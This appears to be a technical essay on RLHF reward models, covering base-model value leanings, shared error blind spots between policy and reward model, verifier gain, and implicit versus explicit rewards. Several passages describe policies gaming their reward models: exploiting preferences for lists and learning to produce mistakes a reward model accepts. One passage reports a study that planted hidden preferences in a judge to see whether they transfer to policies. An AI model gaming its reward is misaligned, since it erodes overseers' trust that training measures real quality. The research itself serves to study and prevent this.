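The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.3, for a log-ratio of about 1.1. A scrap of code that neither model would ever write might have probabilities of $10^{-18}$ and $10^{-12}$, and its log-ratio would be 13.8. To stop such tokens from filling the top of the list, Christian and colleagues weight each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

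$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p),$$

with $p$ for the first model and $q$ for the second. "Freedom" then scores 0.22 and the scrap of code practically zero. As a check, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with ten words related to authority, and the weighted score put all ten at the top of the ranking.

In a comparison of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second from last, above only a marker for bold text. The researchers then compared every Gemma 2 size with seven Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size. The wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that larger models differ more in their values, because the score also rises when a model concentrates its probability on a single answer.

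The tokenizer may also exaggerate the contrast. The tokens that Llama favours more than Gemma include "Un", "Har" and "Wis", which are probably the beginnings of words such as "Unity", "Harmony" and "Wisdom". At least two of these words are closer to communion than to agency, but a comparison of single tokens doesn't count them as communion words.

The log-probabilities can't pass directly into a reward model, because developers remove the output layer that produces them. They keep the rest of the network, whose hidden states made "freedom" or "love" likely, and a new scoring layer can use the same features. Christian and colleagues show that the leanings match before and after the conversion, but they leave the mechanism to later work.

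### How much preference data removes the leaning

Public reward models differ in their data and training settings, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 Skywork comparisons and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

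In the Skywork runs, the gap narrowed over the first few thousand steps and then stayed roughly constant. The two reward models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its score for "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy". The source of the comparisons made little difference to the final gap, but the number of comparisons mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap.

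Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, didn't follow this pattern. They favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma-based ones. This leaning didn't shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown, and the gap between Qwen and the other bases remained after 106,000 pairs.

The gap was also large in two public GRM reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers kept the original output layer and added a term to the loss that preserves the model's ability to write text. This could well preserve the base model's leanings too. But the GRM models also learned from different data, and no run tested the extra term separately.

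Christian and colleagues trained adapters on frozen base weights, with a fairly low learning rate. Training all the weights might remove more of the leaning, or do so sooner, so their figure of 100,000 pairs isn't a general threshold.

Targeted comparisons can change a reward model much faster than general-purpose ones. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs chosen to teach a preference for harmful answers. The Llama-based reward model also preferred harmful answers when scoring responses to open-ended questions outside its training data, while a control that learned a harmless preference with the same settings did not. Language models trained on the same 1,000 pairs changed less.

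Base-model leanings therefore probably last because ordinary preference data rarely contradict them, not because training can't change them. If agency and communion rarely distinguish the better answer from the worse one, even hundreds of thousands of pairs may only weakly change how the model weighs them. A developer who cares about a particular leaning might do better to write a thousand comparisons about it than to collect another 100,000 general ones. Nobody appears to have tried this for agency and communion.

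### Is the training corpus responsible?

The experiments in the 2026 paper support the claim that the base model's family affects the reward model's biases. The paper's title goes further and attributes the biases to pretraining, and its discussion points to the enormous amount of text involved. But Llama and Gemma differ in many ways, and the results rule out only some of those differences as the explanation.

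| Possible cause of the gap | What the results show |
|---|---|
| Preference data and reward model training | Can't explain the gap in the controlled runs, where both were identical |
| Post-training of the base model | Can't be the only cause, because the pretrained models already differ |
| Model size | Unlikely to be the main cause, because the gap appears at every combination of sizes |
| Chance in a single pretraining run | Unlikely to be the whole cause, because the gap appears in several models from each family |
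| Tokenizer and architecture | Not separated from the corpus |
| Pretraining corpus | Not separated from the tokenizer and architecture |

Chance differences in pretraining can make reward models behave quite differently on new answers, even when their base models share an architecture and corpus. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google model, on the same corpus at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they saw. Reward models built from them were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, in both summarisation and dialogue.

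Random seeds alone are unlikely to make every Llama model differ from every Gemma model in the same direction. However, models in the same family are not independent tests, because developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one from that family. An accident in the larger model's training could then show up in all of them.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives direct evidence that pretraining text can have lasting effects on a language model. It compared models, none of them reward models, that had identical post-training but different mixes of pretraining text. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on the unfiltered mix. But extra text about misbehaving AI also led to less misalignment after post-training, so a corpus can affect a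 model without passing on the attitudes in its text.

An experiment to isolate the effect of the pretraining corpus needs base models that differ only in their corpus. *DataDecide* (2025) provides such models, with up to 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different corpora. A researcher could take the largest models from several of these corpora, with a few random seeds for each, train them all into reward models on the same preference data, and rank the agency and communion words with each one. If reward models from different corpora differed more than reward models from different seeds, that would show that the corpus has an effect. A stronger test would add increasing amounts of text about personal achievement to one corpus and check whether agency words rise in the rankings as the amount grows.

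No published study appears to have done this with reward models. The experiment would also have limits, because models with 1 billion parameters may not answer such prompts sensibly, and the gap between Llama and Gemma seemed to grow with model size. A developer can expect a reward model's leanings to change with its base model's family but, until someone runs the experiment, can't predict the direction from a description of the corpus.

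### What a matched or mismatched pair does to the policy

The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy near its starting point, so the policy's initial leanings already affect the result. A reward model from the same base may add those leanings a second time.

Suppose a policy initially answers "love" 80% of the time and "freedom" 20%. A matched reward model scores "love" higher by 0.1, and a mismatched one scores "freedom" higher by 0.1. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the best balance between score and penalty multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4. The policy then answers "love" 97% of the time with the matched reward model and 35% of the time with the mismatched one. A reward model that scored the two words equally would leave it at 80%.

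In this example, a reward model that shares the policy's base would exaggerate the policy's existing leaning, and one from another family would bring in that family's leaning, so neither is neutral. This is an inference from the reward models' scores, because Christian and colleagues didn't train any policies with them. A related effect is better documented. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model.

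The closest test with trained policies is *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), which planted hidden preferences in the judge. The policies, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. Each policy's judge was a copy of the same model that had been told, or fine-tuned, to love a particular animal. The reward was the probability the judge gave to the list, and the policy trained on these scores with GRPO. Kim and Choi paired each run with a second run that used a judge given a preference for a different animal, then measured whether the two policies had come to favour different animals.

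The policies shifted toward the judge's preferred animal in 17 of 46 usable set-ups, after a correction for the number of tests. This happened even though the rules barred the animals' names and gave any list that broke them the lowest reward in its group, although in one of the 17, words that implied an animal did appear during training. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by a few per cent, and the animals the policies named in their answers changed in only two set-ups. Policies also shifted in similar experiments with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, but in two of the six set-ups with a clear effect at the end of training, the policy moved away from the judge's preference.

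No set-up met the same criterion when the judge came from the other model family. None of the 16 set-ups with 8-billion-parameter judges met it either, even when the judge and the policy were both Llama or both Qwen models. These judges' preferences did affect their scores, but they favoured different lists from those a copy of the policy would have favoured. In this experiment, sharing a model family was not enough to transfer the preference, and only a judge made from the policy's own checkpoint had a detectable effect.

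Kim and Choi used language models as judges, whose log-probabilities are much closer to the policy's own than a trained reward model's scores would be. Their meaningless lists also rule out the usual way a reward model passes on its leanings, which is to score answers about love higher so that the policy learns to write them. A mismatched reward model could still pass on its leanings that way.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked more ordinary leanings through training. They trained two policies, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, on two preference datasets, with DPO and with PPO. The policies had to choose what a person would say about a friend's cake or poem after privately rating it from one to five stars. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each policy gave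 to being informative, being kind and appearing a certain way to the listener.

Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did with both datasets and both methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the policies did not converge. All the PPO runs used one reward model, ArmoRM, which was built on Llama 3 8B and so came from the same broad family as the Llama policy but not the Qwen policy. Qwen still gave more weight to being informative after training with ArmoRM.

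The four PPO runs did converge on one measure, the balance between informative and kind that the speaker wants to project. It settled at about 0.7 in all four, on a scale where 1 means fully informative, while the DPO runs with Qwen ended near 1. A shared reward model might have made the PPO policies converge, but PPO and DPO differ in other ways too. Repeating the PPO runs with two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, both trained on the same comparisons, would show whether a policy picks up its reward model's tendencies.

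## Does a shared base hide the policy's mistakes from the reward model?

Suppose a policy often fails to reverse the inequality sign when it divides by a negative number. Asked to solve −2x > 6, it answers x > −3 instead of x < −3. A reward model that makes the same mistake will accept the wrong answer, and it may reject the right one when the policy writes it. Training then makes the mistake more common. This risk is the main reason to build the reward model from a different base, since two models with the same weights and pretraining text may well make the same mistakes.

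The damage depends on how much the reward model's errors overlap with the policy's. Suppose the policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. Two reward models each accept 90% of right answers and 20% of the wrong answers that a typical model writes. The first model's errors are unrelated to the policy's, so it accepts about 60 of the 300 wrong answers. The second shares the misconceptions behind 200 of them, so it accepts all 200 and 20 of the other 100.

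| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 630 | 630 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 220 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 91% | 74% |

Filtering with the first reward model raises accuracy from 70% to 91%, while filtering with the second barely improves on the policy alone. The two reward models might score equally on a benchmark of answers from many other models, because most of those answers contain different mistakes from the policy's.

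A shared base doesn't make this overlap inevitable. The reward model also learns from preference data, and it could learn the rule from a few hundred comparisons in which people chose x < −3. Its task is also easier than the policy's, since it only has to judge a finished answer. Experiments are needed to measure how much overlap remains after training.

### A lean towards familiar answers

Malik and colleagues looked for one sign of this in the reward models they had trained for RewardBench 2. They had each reward model rank eight language models' answers to each of 977 chat prompts, then averaged the ranks that each language model received.

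The evidence for bias comes from comparing how reward models rank the same answers. A high rank alone is no evidence of bias, because some of the eight models write better answers than others. But if Qwen-based reward models rank Qwen's answers second on average and Llama-based ones rank them third, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference.

The reward models slightly favoured answers from their own base model or its close relatives, and the effect was statistically significant. It appeared with Tulu, Llama and Qwen bases, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The training data had a separate effect, as reward models trained on the Tulu comparisons, some of which contain Tulu's own answers, favoured Tulu more than those trained on the Skywork comparisons.

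This lean is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nobody checked whether the favoured answers were wrong. A uniform lean also has no effect on GRPO, which only compares the policy's answers with one another. The lean matters if it varies among those answers, for instance if it raises the scores of typical answers by 0.3 more than those of unusual ones. Training would then favour the policy's habits, including the bad ones. A lean can also distort comparisons between answers from different models, which is one reason the benchmark uses a wide pool of models.

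The best-of-16 results from the same project fit the idea of a shared blind spot better. Llama-based reward models picked better answers from the Tulu policy's samples than the Tulu-based ones did. However, the Llama-based models were also more accurate on the benchmark as a whole, so they may have been better at scoring any model's answers.

### Verifiers from the same family and from others

A more direct test is to count how many wrong answers a model accepts from itself, from related models and from unrelated ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran this test on 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and from a set of reasoning models released by DeepSeek.

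One model, the solver, answered questions from nine sets. Three sets contained artificial problems: Sudoku grids, logic formulas and matrix multiplication. The others covered school and competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science, and general knowledge in the natural and social sciences. A second model, the verifier, read the question and the solver's answer, reasoned in writing, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

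The main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's own accuracy. If the solver is right with probability $a$, and the verifier accepts a share $T$ of right answers and a share $F$ of wrong ones, then

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F} - a.$$

In the example with 1,000 questions, $a$ is 0.7 and $T$ is 0.9. With independent errors, $F$ is 0.2 and the gain is 21 points. Overlapping errors raise $F$ to 0.73 and reduce the gain to 4 points. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a gain of zero.

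The formula gives the improvement if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. To test it under a realistic limit, Lu and colleagues ran 144 pairs of models with at most ten attempts per question. The formula predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

Among the 21 post-trained models, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, a little larger when it checked answers from others in its family, and largest when it checked answers from other families. Models that solved more problems were more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

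Lu and colleagues also compared solver-verifier pairs by how similar their written solutions were. In 108 pairs from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain was lower. A second measure of similarity, the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, gave the same result. Within families, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from more similar solvers, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

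Post-training widened the difference. The post-trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models solved problems better than their pretrained versions and were better at verifying other families' answers. But they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves.

### How far the family result can be trusted

Part of this pattern may arise because some solvers have more room to improve than others. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is also strong, whereas its average over other families includes weak solvers that can gain far more. The share of wrong answers accepted isn't limited in this way, but a strong solver's mistakes tend to come from hard questions, where answers are harder for any verifier to judge. A fairer test would keep the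 solver fixed and compare equally capable verifiers from different families.

The study's families also don't match base models neatly. Lu and colleagues count the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model as two families, so their analysis of all 37 models puts Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in different families. The DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 reasoning model. Some of the "cross-family" pairs therefore share a base model. The results are better evidence about models that write alike than about models that share weights.

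Lu and colleagues suggest another explanation for the reasoning models, which is that they often check their work while solving a problem and so leave few mistakes for a second check to find. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These models could still have a blind spot, since the mistakes that survive a model's own check are the ones it is least able to detect.

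Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic formulas and school mathematics than for questions of fact. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated numbers, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it. On factual questions, a verifier from another family helps only if it has learned facts that the solver hasn't.

All these verifiers were ordinary language models following a written prompt. A reward model is also trained on thousands of labelled comparisons, which may correct some of its base model's errors. The study therefore gives good reason to suspect shared blind spots in reward models, but it doesn't estimate their size.

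### Errors that unrelated models share

Choosing a reward model from a different family than the policy reduces the overlap in their errors but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a test with four options, two models that picked at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

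That can be consistent with the finding that strong models make better verifiers for other families, because a strong model makes fewer errors overall. If a weak verifier is wrong on 40% of questions and shares half of those errors with the solver, it misses the solver's mistake on 20% of questions. A strong verifier that is wrong on 10% and shares 80% of those errors misses it on only 8%.

*Helping or Herding?*, an older paper, provides the cleanest evidence about pretrained weights. Eisenstein and colleagues also combined reward models built on their T5 copies into ensembles, for example by averaging the scores, so that one member's mistake would count for less. Ensembles built from separately pretrained copies gave better results than ensembles whose members shared one pretrained copy and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The architecture, corpus and preference data were the same,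 so members with the same pretrained weights must have had more errors in common.

The policy could still exploit the separately pretrained ensembles. When the researchers optimised for helpfulness, for example, the policy wrote more and more of its answers as lists, and averaging the reward models' scores didn't stop it because all the models favoured lists. If five reward models each accept 20% of wrong answers independently, the chance that all five accept a given wrong answer is about 0.03%. But if all five have learned from the same comparisons that lists are good, a wrong answer written as a list may get past every one of them. Pretraining reward models separately does little to prevent errors that come from the preference data.

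### When the policy is its own reward model

The overlap is greatest when the policy scores its own answers, as in DPO. The implicit reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training started. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

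where $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. If the chosen answer has become four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 their rewards are about 0.14 and −0.07.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared such implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have the usual scoring layer. They built both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss, so only the way of calculating the score differed. The table shows the average accuracy on pairs of answers, where guessing would score 50%.

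| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
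| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward models did much worse when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. After training on RewardMATH, they could barely distinguish good answers from bad ones in another set of math problems, while the explicit models did so almost perfectly.

The reason is that an implicit reward attaches to particular tokens. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the preference data contain one comparison, in which "Yes" beats "No". To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that training changes only the output layer, that each answer is a single token, and that $\beta$ is 1. One round of training might change the probabilities like this:

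| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Sure (not in the data) | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.40 |
| No (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.40 |
| Nope (not in the data) | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.40 |

An implicit reward model gives "Sure" and "Nope" the same reward, even though they mean opposite things, because both lost probability to "Yes" in the same proportion. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state. If the hidden states for "Yes" and "Sure" are similar, raising the score for one also raises it for the other. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this simplified setting, an implicit reward model never does better than chance on pairs of new tokens, however long it trains.

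With longer answers, implicit reward models can do worse than chance. In one experiment, the researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds were perfect on the original answers. The explicit models were also perfect on paraphrases, but training had taught the implicit ones to prefer the paraphrases that disagreed, so they chose correctly only about 2% of the time.

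An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing them need not put it at a disadvantage. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit one's 98.0%, but could not write a single valid route.

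To score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$, the model needs to raise the probability of right answers by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.1, that factor is about 7.4. A model that initially finds a valid route once in a billion attempts can therefore learn to rank every answer correctly and still find a valid route less than once in 100 million attempts.

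Two reward models can therefore start from the same weights, learn from the same data and still make very different mistakes. An explicit reward model built from the policy's checkpoint doesn't have to repeat the errors in the policy's own probabilities. But implicit reward models aren't always worse. After training on chat, they were about ten points more accurate than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

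### What a separate reward model adds

It is not obvious how a reward model could improve a policy if both start from the same checkpoint and learn from the same comparisons. Passing the data through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling new answers doesn't produce any new human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, RLHF gives the same policy as training directly on the comparisons. The conditions are that the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's probabilities can, and that both stages of training find the best possible solution.

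In practice, training a reward model first helped. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to write summaries, and built the policy and the reward model from the same SFT checkpoint and the same preference data. They trained one policy directly on the comparisons with DPO. For another, they had the policy write 25 summaries of each text, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and the worst as a new pair for DPO. The policies trained with the reward model won more often when GPT-4o judged their summaries. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already learned from the same comparisons, with no new human labels.

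A reward model that shared the policy's base model and training data still detected faults in the policy's answers, and correcting those faults improved the policy. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the blind-spot argument.

Swamy and colleagues think a reward model can work with a shared base because judging is often easier than writing. A model can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find the route, it has to know which way to turn at every junction. If a simple rule for judging is easier to learn from limited comparisons than the policy itself, the reward model can learn the rule, and reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that satisfies it.

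They also tested other explanations. Adding prompts until the policy had almost three times as much training data barely improved it, so the gain didn't come just from extra samples. The reward model still helped when all the preference data came from the SFT policy, so it didn't depend on comparisons between many different models. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, as one would expect if judging summaries is fairly simple.

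Both projects found explicit reward models more accurate than implicit ones on data like their training data, but they disagree about the reason. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between writing and judging may explain why RLHF gives better policies than DPO. But they argue that it can't explain why implicit reward models are less accurate, because their own implicit model could recognise valid routes without being able to write any. Token-level errors explain the lower accuracy better.

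The summarisation experiments did not test a reward model from another model family, as the smaller and larger reward models were Pythia models too. The results show that a related reward model can correct many of the policy's mistakes, but an unrelated one might have corrected more.

### PRIME

A method called PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), gets good results from a reward model that is almost a twin of the policy. PRIME trains language models on mathematics and coding problems and uses an implicit reward for every token:

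$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point, and $\pi_\phi$ is a second language model that serves as the reward model. It starts from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy. During training, it keeps learning from the policy's latest answers, which a program marks as right or wrong.

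The researchers also tried starting from a reward model they had trained specially for the task on additional data, but the plain SFT checkpoint reportedly did better. They suggest that a reward model with the same starting point as the policy is less affected by distribution shift, because it learns only from answers that the policy writes.

PRIME avoids the blind-spot problem because its correctness labels come from a program outside both models. If the policy answers x > −3, the program marks the answer wrong, and the reward model learns from that label even if it initially made the same mistake. Most open-ended tasks have no such program. A reward model for essays or medical advice depends on its preference data and its base model's knowledge, so a shared mistake could persist throughout training.

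### Less biased, but noisier

A reward model from a different base may avoid the policy's blind spots and still train the policy less well. Suppose a right answer should score one point higher than a wrong one. A matched reward model scores almost everything correctly, but on inequalities, which make up 5% of the prompts, it always gives the higher score to the answer with the wrong sign. A mismatched reward model does not make this mistake, but it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. The matched model ranks 5% of pairs wrongly and the mismatched one about 24%, so the matched one looks far better on a test.

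The matched reward model pushes the policy towards the wrong sign every time. The mismatched one scores the right answer higher in 76% of comparisons, whatever the topic, so over many samples the policy should learn the correct rule, though more slowly.

But random errors average out only if they change from one answer to the next. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so if it overrates a particular phrasing, the error persists and the policy can find it. Suppose an unrelated reward model accepts 20% of wrong answers, independently of the policy's own errors. If the policy writes 16 different wrong answers to a hard question, the chance that at least one is accepted is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. Reinforcement learning will then make that answer more likely. An unrelated base changes which mistakes the reward model accepts, but with enough optimization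 the policy can learn to make those mistakes instead.

A developer can measure this trade-off before training. The policy answers a set of questions with known solutions, and each candidate reward model scores those answers. The developer sets each reward model's threshold so that it accepts 90% of the right answers, then counts how many of the wrong ones it accepts. With 300 wrong answers, a rate of 20% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, precise enough to reveal a large blind spot. Repeating the count with the policy's latest answers during training would show whether the policy has started making new mistakes that the reward model accepts.
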